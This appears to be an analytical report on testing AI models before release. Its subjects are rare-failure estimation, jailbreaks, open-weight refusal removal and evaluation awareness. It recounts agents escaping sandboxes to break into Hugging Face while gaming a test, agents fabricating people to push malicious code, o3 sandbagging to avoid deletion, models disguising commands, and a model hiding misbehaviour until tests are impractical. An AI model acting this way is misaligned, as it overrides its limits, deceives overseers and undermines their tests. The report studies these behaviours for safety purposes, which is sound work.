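They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests of this kind, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake because it reassures the developer. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten did worse, and 72% of its forecasts were too low.

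Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of the instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their sample. They expect the line to continue further, but a day of ChatGPT use is about two million times larger than a sample of 900 prompts, and nobody has checked a forecast that far beyond its sample.

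### Weighted sampling

Another approach deliberately makes failures more common, then corrects for this. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. They sample replies from this version and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write each of those answers. Each harmful answer then counts as a thousandth, so the estimated rate for the original is one in 10,000.

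They compared these estimates with plain sampling of 10,000 replies per request. Weighted sampling was about as accurate with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate a rate near one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each. In the 10,000 plain samples per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests, although nobody had used any trick to get around its training.

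Williams and colleagues suggest weighting deployment simulations in a similar way. Developers are well placed to do this because they have the model's weights, which Angell's method requires and most outside testers lack. But Angell and colleagues tested only small models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, and relied on other models to judge harm. They also couldn't check their lowest estimates, because a one-in-a-million failure will rarely appear in 10,000 replies.

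Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested their method on much rarer events whose rates they could calculate separately. Usually, the event was a chosen word appearing in a short text. They trained a copy of the model to produce the word more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original, and then weighted the results to estimate the original model's rate. For words that GPT-2 Small used in between one in 100 million and one in 10 million texts, they needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of attempts. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even after accounting for training the copy, their method was more than 800 times as efficient.

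Kaur said in advance that the boundary would move if someone found a search method that took less than ten times the work to find a flaw ten times rarer. Yang and colleagues seem to have found one for a narrow case. With 128 samples after training, their typical error was about the same for events at one in 10 million as for events at one in a billion. But they tested GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, and a single word is much easier to define than bad medical advice. The gain shrank to 35-fold at best when the event required three words in a fixed order, and to 11-fold when the words could come in any order.

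Weighted sampling can also give false reassurance. If a failure can happen in several ways and the altered copy learns only some of them, the estimate will usually be too low. The usual checks may not reveal this, because they use only the failures the copy produced. For example, a copy trained to congratulate people bluntly for quitting lithium might never produce the gentler replies that do the same harm.

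### Estimates without an example

Weighted sampling fails if nobody can produce the behaviour at all. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, proposed a way to estimate the behaviour's probability even then. They run ordinary inputs through a model, record its activations, and fit a simple probability distribution to them. They then calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region that would lead to the unwanted output, even if no input they tried landed there.

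The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well their method models the distribution of activations. It splits the activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so that it can combine any value of one with any value of the other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, points out that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Some of the combinations that the method counts may never occur in real activations, and counting them biases the estimate. The method also estimates the probability of only a single next word, so it is still far from a test that a developer could use to decide on a release.

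### Rare failures without access to the weights

Outside testers with only black-box access can search for a rare failure in stages and estimate its rate. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model write far too much. They generated 1,000 random prompts, kept the 10% that produced the longest replies, and altered these slightly to get a new set whose replies were at least as long. They repeated this until enough replies exceeded the length limit. Each stage keeps one prompt in ten, so if a third of the replies were too long after three stages, the estimated rate would be about one in 3,000.

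That was roughly their result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and replies of at least 20,000 tokens. It took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would probably have produced only one or two such replies. GPT-5.4 exceeded the limit on about 1.3% of prompts. These rates don't apply to ordinary users, because the prompts were nearly random strings of words and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those meant for Claude. For the study's open models, generating the prompts from a different vocabulary changed some estimates by as much as a hundredfold.

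Searching in stages works only for a failure that comes in degrees. Length does, so a tester can tell that a 2,000-token reply is closer to the limit than a 500-token one. For advice about medication, a judge could rate how strongly each reply approves of the user's plan. That would work only if the prompts that produce highly rated replies were similar to those that produce dangerous replies. If a model congratulated one user for quitting lithium but answered every similar message carefully, searching in stages would be no better than guessing.

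## Flaws that depend on attackers, tools and long conversations

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that test messages resemble the ones users will send. That assumption fails when someone tries to break the model, connects it to tools its developer never tried, or talks to it every day for months. In these cases, what people do after release helps cause the harm, and a test of the model alone may miss it.

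### Attacks on a model's safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of the institute's testing, up to October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it attacked. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards.

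Some models have become much harder to jailbreak. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new attack. The comparison covers only one pair of models, in one of the most heavily defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming, Davies also calls attack time a rough measure.

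The team took about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological requests but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A system card that reports only the best-defended topic can therefore be very misleading about the others. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

The pattern has continued with more recent models. In 2026, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. OpenAI reports that its later GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

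That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to check for misuse and has staff who act against abusive accounts. A larger problem is that a test set contains only attacks somebody has already thought of.

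How rarely a flaw appears in ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk from attackers, who don't pick their messages at random. A wording that occurs once in a billion ordinary messages may never come up by accident, but anyone can use it after an attacker publishes it. Developers learn more about this risk by measuring how much skill and time an attack takes than how often ordinary users get a harmful answer.

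Developers know that jailbreaks exist but can't list them, much as the blood authority knew that some bags were infected but couldn't tell which. Given AISI's record, a competent red team with a few days would probably find a universal jailbreak in almost any model, so how hard the jailbreak was to find is a better measure of a developer's care than whether one exists. A developer has little excuse for a model that can be broken by a publicly known attack, or that answers some harmful requests without a jailbreak, as AISI found in some cases. An attack that someone invents a year after release is much easier to excuse, provided the developer watches for new attacks and fixes them promptly.

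How well a model resists attack seems to depend mostly on how much effort the company put into its defences, and less on the state of the science. When the institute compared models' general capability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A weak safeguard is therefore fairly good evidence that the developer chose to put its effort elsewhere.

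The amount of testing a developer can reasonably do is also rising. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But Davies expects attackers to keep pace with defenders, so a system that withstands today's attacks may not withstand next year's.

### Capabilities that arrive after release

Users can make a released model more capable. They can let it work for longer, connect it to private data, or build a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and break a task into steps). If a developer tests the model with a weak scaffold or gives it little time to work, the result is therefore only a lower bound on what users can get it to do.

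AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why small budgets are especially misleading for hard tasks. The number of tokens an AI agent needs is roughly proportional to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model could finish a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens.

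The institute's two reports contain these measured gains:

| What the testers changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Budget for hacking tasks, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | The length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 |
| Budget for software tasks, from 1 million to 10 million tokens | About 25% better performance |
| Scaffold for hacking tasks, after two weeks of improvements | Nearly 10 percentage points more success |
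| Scaffold for software tasks, best outside version against a minimal one, late 2024 | Almost 40% higher success rate |

In the third case, the improved scaffold also matched the old one's performance using about 13% as many tokens. A capability that is too expensive for most attackers at launch can become affordable later, even if the model doesn't change.

Larger computing budgets don't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Developers should therefore trust a clean result from a low-budget test much less when they are testing for hacking than when they are testing medical answers.

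A developer could have tested its model at several budgets and checked whether the score was still rising at the largest. It could also have given its engineers a couple of weeks to improve the scaffold, as the institute did. It could not have tried a scaffold that nobody had built yet, but steady gains from earlier scaffolds are a good reason to leave a safety margin. A developer that hosts its own model can also repeat the test when a better scaffold appears.

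#### Models that anyone can change

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't fix flaws in the copies that other people already run. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and according to AISI, basic techniques cheaply remove its trained refusals. Users can also switch off any separate monitoring programs.

A test of whether an open-weight model refuses harmful requests is therefore almost irrelevant to what a determined user can do with it. Before release, the developer could instead strip the refusals from a copy and train it on dangerous material, as such a user would, then measure how capable it becomes. This takes skill and money, but no access or knowledge that the developer lacks.

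Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that its effects might not survive further training. A developer that relies on filtering would therefore need to test the filtered model after further training as well as before.

Developers of open models can also get early warning from closed ones. In July 2026, the institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company about to publish weights can look at what closed models of similar strength have done since their release, including with scaffolds built after those models came out.

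### Long conversations and memory

In 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards can weaken over long exchanges. On the first day, an assistant might tell a man with a psychiatric illness to see his doctor, then agree 300 messages later that he no longer needs his pills. Testers who asked about medication in a new conversation would see only the good answer.

Deployment simulation covers only part of this problem, because the new model writes a single reply and the user never reacts to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. This suggests drift has little effect on the average rate across ChatGPT. The result is weaker evidence about the few people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day, because they make up a small part of a random sample.

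A simple calculation shows how a single-reply test could miss the danger. Suppose a model that has behaved well so far starts endorsing a dangerous plan in one reply out of 1,000. Once it has done so, it tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, and has only a 10% chance of correcting itself in each later reply. In a very long conversation, the share of bad replies, b, settles at the level where new slips balance corrections:

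(1 − b) × 0.001 = b × 0.1

This makes b about 1%, ten times the rate in a fresh conversation. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic did find that Claude Opus 4.5 recovered poorly when it took over conversations from older models.

A developer can test for this by having another model play a user who is giving up medication and ask the same question after one, 20 and 200 messages. A thousand conversations of 200 exchanges would require 200,000 replies from the model, which a large company could easily afford. The developer can also load invented memories into a test account and check whether they make the answers worse.

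Developers seem able to make progress on this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer conversations. It also says the model is safer in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. These results concern attacks and high-risk requests, so they don't show that the model would also resist months of friendly persuasion.

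Imitating a real person who changes over those months is much harder. A simulated user follows a script or another model's predictions, while a real one may become lonelier, trust the chatbot more and start asking different questions because of its answers. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that developers can't fully anticipate this feedback by testing before release. A developer could therefore be excused for missing how one user's beliefs developed over half a year, but hardly for never testing a conversation longer than a few messages.

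### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents can cause harm while their developer is still testing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. The trouble had begun two months earlier.

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. The agents could still fetch software packages from a shared internal service. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on this service asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Others found such notes and started leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

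OpenAI's technical report describes another warning, an alert from a security tool on 27 June. Staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. They advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response had not understood how significant the messages were.

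The agents set up a new message board the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used it and about 700 joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, and on 20 July connected it to the break-in.

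The agents attacked Hugging Face, without being told to, while trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already worked out the answers they needed but believed the grading program would also check how they had found them, so they looked for information about the grader. OpenAI's version did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

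#### How the test contributed

When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' maximum capability. It had also let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. Both are good ways to find out what a model can do. But agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the message board, so allowing more reasoning made the test more dangerous as well as more informative.

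After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions of the real product. A test of the finished product might therefore have revealed almost none of this behaviour. The test without those protections revealed it only when the model targeted another company's systems.

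The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident within days of OpenAI's disclosure. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

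The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access. It had accepted that risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some tasks also contained mistakes that made them look impossible to solve by permitted means, although agents misbehaved in some runs without such mistakes. So an expert government tester made much the same misjudgement as OpenAI, which makes it harder to call OpenAI's original design unusually careless.

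#### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI could not have listed the software weaknesses that its agents would exploit, because some were unknown even to the software's maker. But it didn't need that list to see the danger, because by late May its staff had seen agents pass messages and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response. Hindsight bias is a concern here, but the decision on 27 June to let the test continue came before the harm, and a judge can assess it on what the staff knew that day.

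OpenAI also had monitors that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It says the monitors it was using in August, which it had improved after studying the incident, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The July version might have done worse, though the agents wrote so openly about hacking that it would probably have flagged some of it.

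The records of such a test may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors read. The two investigations either looked at different records or disagree, and a developer that wants to rely on its test logs would need to find out which.

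The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a final check before release would not have applied to it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. Developers need some evidence that agents like these behave safely before giving them access to any system connected to the outside world, including test systems.

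### Testing agents on simulated systems

A developer can reduce this risk by having another model simulate the tools, as Williams and colleagues did convincingly for coding sessions. But simulation gets harder as agents do more. A typical session can involve hundreds of requests to tools, and each simulated response has to be consistent with the changes that earlier requests made to the files, programs and network.

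Their simulator relied partly on the record of the original session. If the new agent makes the same request as the old one, the simulator can return the same answer. The record is less useful when the new agent acts very differently, as it may when it behaves dangerously in a new way. For example, no earlier session could have shown how Hugging Face's servers would respond to a break-in.

Realistic simulations also have to include failures. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, and OpenAI's trouble began when agents couldn't get a file. A simulator that always supplies the file would make the agents look safer than they are.

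Even a very good simulator can't include a software weakness that nobody knows about. It can show that an agent tries to break out, but not whether the agent would succeed against the real system. Replaying one session at a time also doesn't show what happens when a thousand agents can leave one another notes.

For a release decision, though, an attempt is often enough evidence. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have given groups of agents impossible tasks in a sealed, simulated network with shared file storage, then counted how often they looked for a way out. By late September, AISI had built simulations that tested for unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (code that other people would go on to install) without putting any outside company at risk. GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

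## Misbehaviour that a model may not show when it recognises a test

A simulated network is useful for finding break-ins only if agents act there as they would on a real one. Many models can now tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a developer can test it carefully, find no misbehaviour and still release it with the flaw.

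A model may recognise a test without saying so, and even a model that says it is being tested may act as it would in real use. The test result is misleading only if recognising the test changes the model's behaviour. There is now plenty of evidence that models recognise tests, but there is less evidence that they behave differently as a result, and it has to come from separate experiments.

### Recognising a test and saying so

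Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in several ways. They gave a fresh copy of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test (a test of conduct rather than skill). Another looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

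| Source of the transcripts | Copy calls it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

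On all the traditional tests in the study, the copy was right 98.9% to 100% of the time. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes about real conversations largely involved users who were trying the model out or wanted help with schoolwork.

These figures show how well the model could identify tests when asked, but not whether it was thinking about tests while it worked. The copy identified every reward-hacking test, but the model's output while doing those tests identified only 1.2% of them as tests.

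A model can also recognise a test without disclosing it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model identified tests correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone who counted only disclosures would have wrongly concluded that the new model recognised tests less often than its predecessor.

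Counts of disclosures can also overstate differences between models. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being in a test than Opus 4.6 did. According to a set of notes also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

Researchers can look in a model's activations for unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's tools found such suspicion in about 29% of Mythos Preview's test transcripts. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic also examined whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness of the test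 was connected to the model's actions. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated which way the choices changed or by how much. A model that recognises a trap and mentions it in its refusal might have refused anyway. The 43% therefore doesn't supply the missing evidence of how much worse Mythos 5.2 would behave if it thought nobody was testing it.

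AISI's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is higher. In 96% of runs in one test before release, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true, so this figure and the 43% can both be right. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which also came out in November, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than before. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes this as a general trend in the company's models.

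### Changing what the model believes

The best way to find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour is to vary only that awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tried this with Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The experiment used a honeypot, a task that gives the model an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with one extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

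Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

This is a large effect, but it comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The line had also stood out in earlier experiments as the most telling change to try, so other wordings might have less effect. It may also work partly as a reminder to behave well. Testing a control line that asked for good behaviour without mentioning a benchmark would help show how much of the effect comes from that reminder.

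Other results from peralice fit the idea that Fable 5.2 recognises artificial traps. Across a set of honeypots, it cheated on about 10% of runs, about a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a scoring flaw that nobody had planted, it exploited the flaw. A developer that looked only at the honeypot results might have concluded that it had nearly solved cheating.

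Apollo Research edited the model's reasoning instead of the prompt, in an experiment described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When the researchers deleted passages in which the model noted that it was in a test, covert misbehaviour increased. It decreased when they inserted such passages, which the model had written elsewhere, into reasoning that had none. Because the effect appeared in both directions, it is hard to attribute to the choice of transcripts. The effect was far from total, and the speaker offers two possible reasons. The model may weigh many considerations at once, or it may still partly recognise the test after the words are deleted.

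### Sandbagging

In the experiments above, models behaved better when they recognised a test. On a test of dangerous skills, a model can look safer by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. A dangerous model that sandbagged could score too low to trigger the safeguards in its developer's safety framework.

O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test and a note saying they would delete models that scored highly. The model worked out the correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted answers that failed the test. Nobody had told it to protect itself, although the note gave it a reason to.

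CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that by late 2025 AISI had found that models could sandbag (deliberately underperform) when prompted, but had no evidence of them trying it spontaneously. This may already be out of date, because *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, reports that Apollo saw Meta's Muse Spark model sandbag to stay in use. Whether that counts as spontaneous depends on how strongly the test scenario hinted at a reason to sandbag.

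In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team trained a handful of models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly.

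Further training worked better. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models returned to full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

A developer may not need that proof to make a release decision. It needs to know what the model can do, and it can use the higher score for that. The training is cheap for a company that has the weights, so a developer that missed a dangerous skill because it never tried this would have a poor excuse. An outside tester with black-box access can't do the training. The models in the game sandbagged because people had trained them to, and the training might work less well on a model that had learned to sandbag on its own.

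### How weak is a clean result?

Many researchers argue that a test that finds no misbehaviour is close to worthless if the model recognised it as a test. This argument depends on four premises, each of which is true for some tests but not others.

1. *The model can tell that it is in a test.* This is true of most traditional tests. It is much less true of replayed conversations, which GPT-5.2 labelled as tests no more often than real ones. The premise is therefore about a particular test as well as a particular model.
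2. *It behaves differently when it can tell.* One line of text had a large effect on Fable 5.2 and almost none on Fable 5.1, although they are successive versions of one product. A developer has to measure this for each new model.
3. *The difference makes it look safer.* Apollo's results point this way, but the reverse can happen. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had in fact connected it to the open internet. A model that attacks a target because it takes the target for a fake may look more dangerous in tests than it would be in ordinary work. It is also dangerous whenever it is wrong about the target.
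4. *The tester cannot see the difference.* This holds for someone who sees only the model's conduct. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, treats the model's action as depending on both the task and the setting, which is either evaluation or deployment. The tester observes only evaluation, so a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in tests produce the same record. More tests of the same kind can't separate them. Written reasoning or activations might.

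Even when all four premises hold, the size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose a flawed model would misbehave in 1% of test scenarios if it took them for real, while a sound model never would. If the flawed model never recognises a test, it has about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 independent scenarios without misbehaving. If it instead recognises 95% of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those, it misbehaves in only 0.05% of scenarios overall and has a 61% chance of passing all 1,000. A developer who gave even odds of a flaw before the test would still have to put the chance at about 38% after a pass.

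If recognition cuts misbehaviour only fivefold, roughly as the extra line did for Fable 5.2, the flawed model passes about 14% of the time. A clean run is then still useful evidence, because it lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 12%. It provides almost no evidence only when the model suppresses almost all of its misbehaviour in almost every scenario. cheema's complaint is important because, without an estimate of recognition's effect on conduct, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of these calculations is closer to the truth.

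#### Situations too expensive to fake

Deployment awareness, a model's ability to recognise real use, poses a harder problem for evaluators. In an online essay written with a co-author, Vojta points out that a model bent on harm doesn't have to spot every test. It can behave well by default and wait for a situation that would be too hard for an evaluator to fake. Someone can type a message about a stolen nuclear arsenal in a minute, so the model should treat it as a test. A company's entire research archive, with working passwords and colleagues who answer email, would be extremely hard to fake, because a few inconsistent details would be enough for the model to recognise the test.

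Vojta assumes a model that is capable, misaligned, strategic and broadly informed about how its developer tests it, but doesn't argue that such models are likely. Vojta acknowledges that the step from "important" to "expensive to fake" is also a conjecture. A developer can avoid some of the expense by testing the model on the developer's real archive with harmful actions blocked, although the model might notice the blocks.

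Still, the argument covers cases that replayed chats mostly miss. These chats are convincing because they were once real, but very few of them give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. A developer can reasonably say that no test would have revealed how such a model would act with real power, but it would then have to explain why it relied on tests when it gave the model that power.

### What tests still catch

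Models still fail tests that they could probably recognise. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a major improvement at working without human help. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, because it had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and went beyond the tasks they gave it.

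A model that recognised a test would have most reason to hide deception and overstepping, but OpenAI's tests found both in GPT-6.1 Astra. If the model did recognise those tests, the failures are more alarming, because it misbehaved anyway. The case doesn't show how much the tests missed, or how GPT-6.1 Astra would have compared with models that passed. Even so, another developer would now find it harder to argue that alignment tests are pointless because models recognise them.

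*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Muse Spark took covert actions even though it recognised the tests, naming Apollo and METR in its reasoning and calling the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 similarly reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that the company's interpretability work indicated the model was aware at the time that it was crossing a line.

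AISI has also caught models cheating in its capability tests. In one hacking test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside service and tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor misses some cases, and more discreet cheating is presumably easier to miss.

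Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to discount a clean result, but seldom a reason to dismiss a failure.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. Birch's fifty blunt questions about lithium look more like an exam than a long, rambling message in which a user mentions the pills halfway through. Replaying real conversations is an easy way to add much of this realism. For agents, the developer also needs tools and data that respond as the real ones would, since an inconsistency can give the test away.

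Restricting what a model can see during tests can backfire. If a model never has internet access in important tests but always has it in real use, internet access reveals that the situation is real. Vojta thinks restrictions could help if developers applied them in both settings, but doubts that developers will do so, because the most valuable work requires the most information. The essay also argues against planting mistakes in real use to make it resemble a test, since developers can copy only the test flaws they have noticed.

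Developers can also interfere with a model's ability to recognise a test. Anthropic has done this by altering a model's activations to suppress its representation of being evaluated, then checking whether it behaves worse. This directly tests whether the model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test, and it works even if the model never mentions its suspicion. However, the change may remove only part of the recognition, or disturb something else.

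Santos-Grueiro tried to remove this recognition through training. A second program predicts from the model's activations whether the model is being tested, and the training penalises the model when the prediction is correct. In theory, a model can behave differently in tests and in use only to the extent that information about the setting reaches the parts that determine its actions. In experiments on two open-weight models, the training reduced sycophancy that depended on who was asking, insecure code that appeared only after a trigger, and leaks of memorised data, without a measurable loss of usefulness.

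The results were mixed, though. With the triggered insecure code, the bad behaviour faded even though the second program could still detect the setting, so the training had not worked as the theory describes. In some runs, stronger training made the bad behaviour come back. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes it harder for a model to behave differently in tests but can't rule it out.

Training a model to stop mentioning tests would be much worse than doing nothing, because it would lower the easiest measure of whether the model knows it is being tested and might not change how often it knows.

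### How far developers can rely on visible reasoning

Much of the evidence comes from chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Without this text, the o3 chemistry result would have looked like an ordinary failing score. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, described monitoring this text as a useful but fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions might destroy that opportunity.

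Reading a model's reasoning can still reveal a lot. In AISI's sabotage tests, among cases where a model continued sabotage that its earlier reasoning had discussed, Mythos Preview's reasoning and conduct didn't match in 65%, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. The check looks for models that reason about sabotage but present their work as harmless, so a tester who read only the finished work would have missed the mismatch. AISI doesn't know why the rate was so much higher for Mythos Preview.

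But models' reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let people monitor frontier models and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

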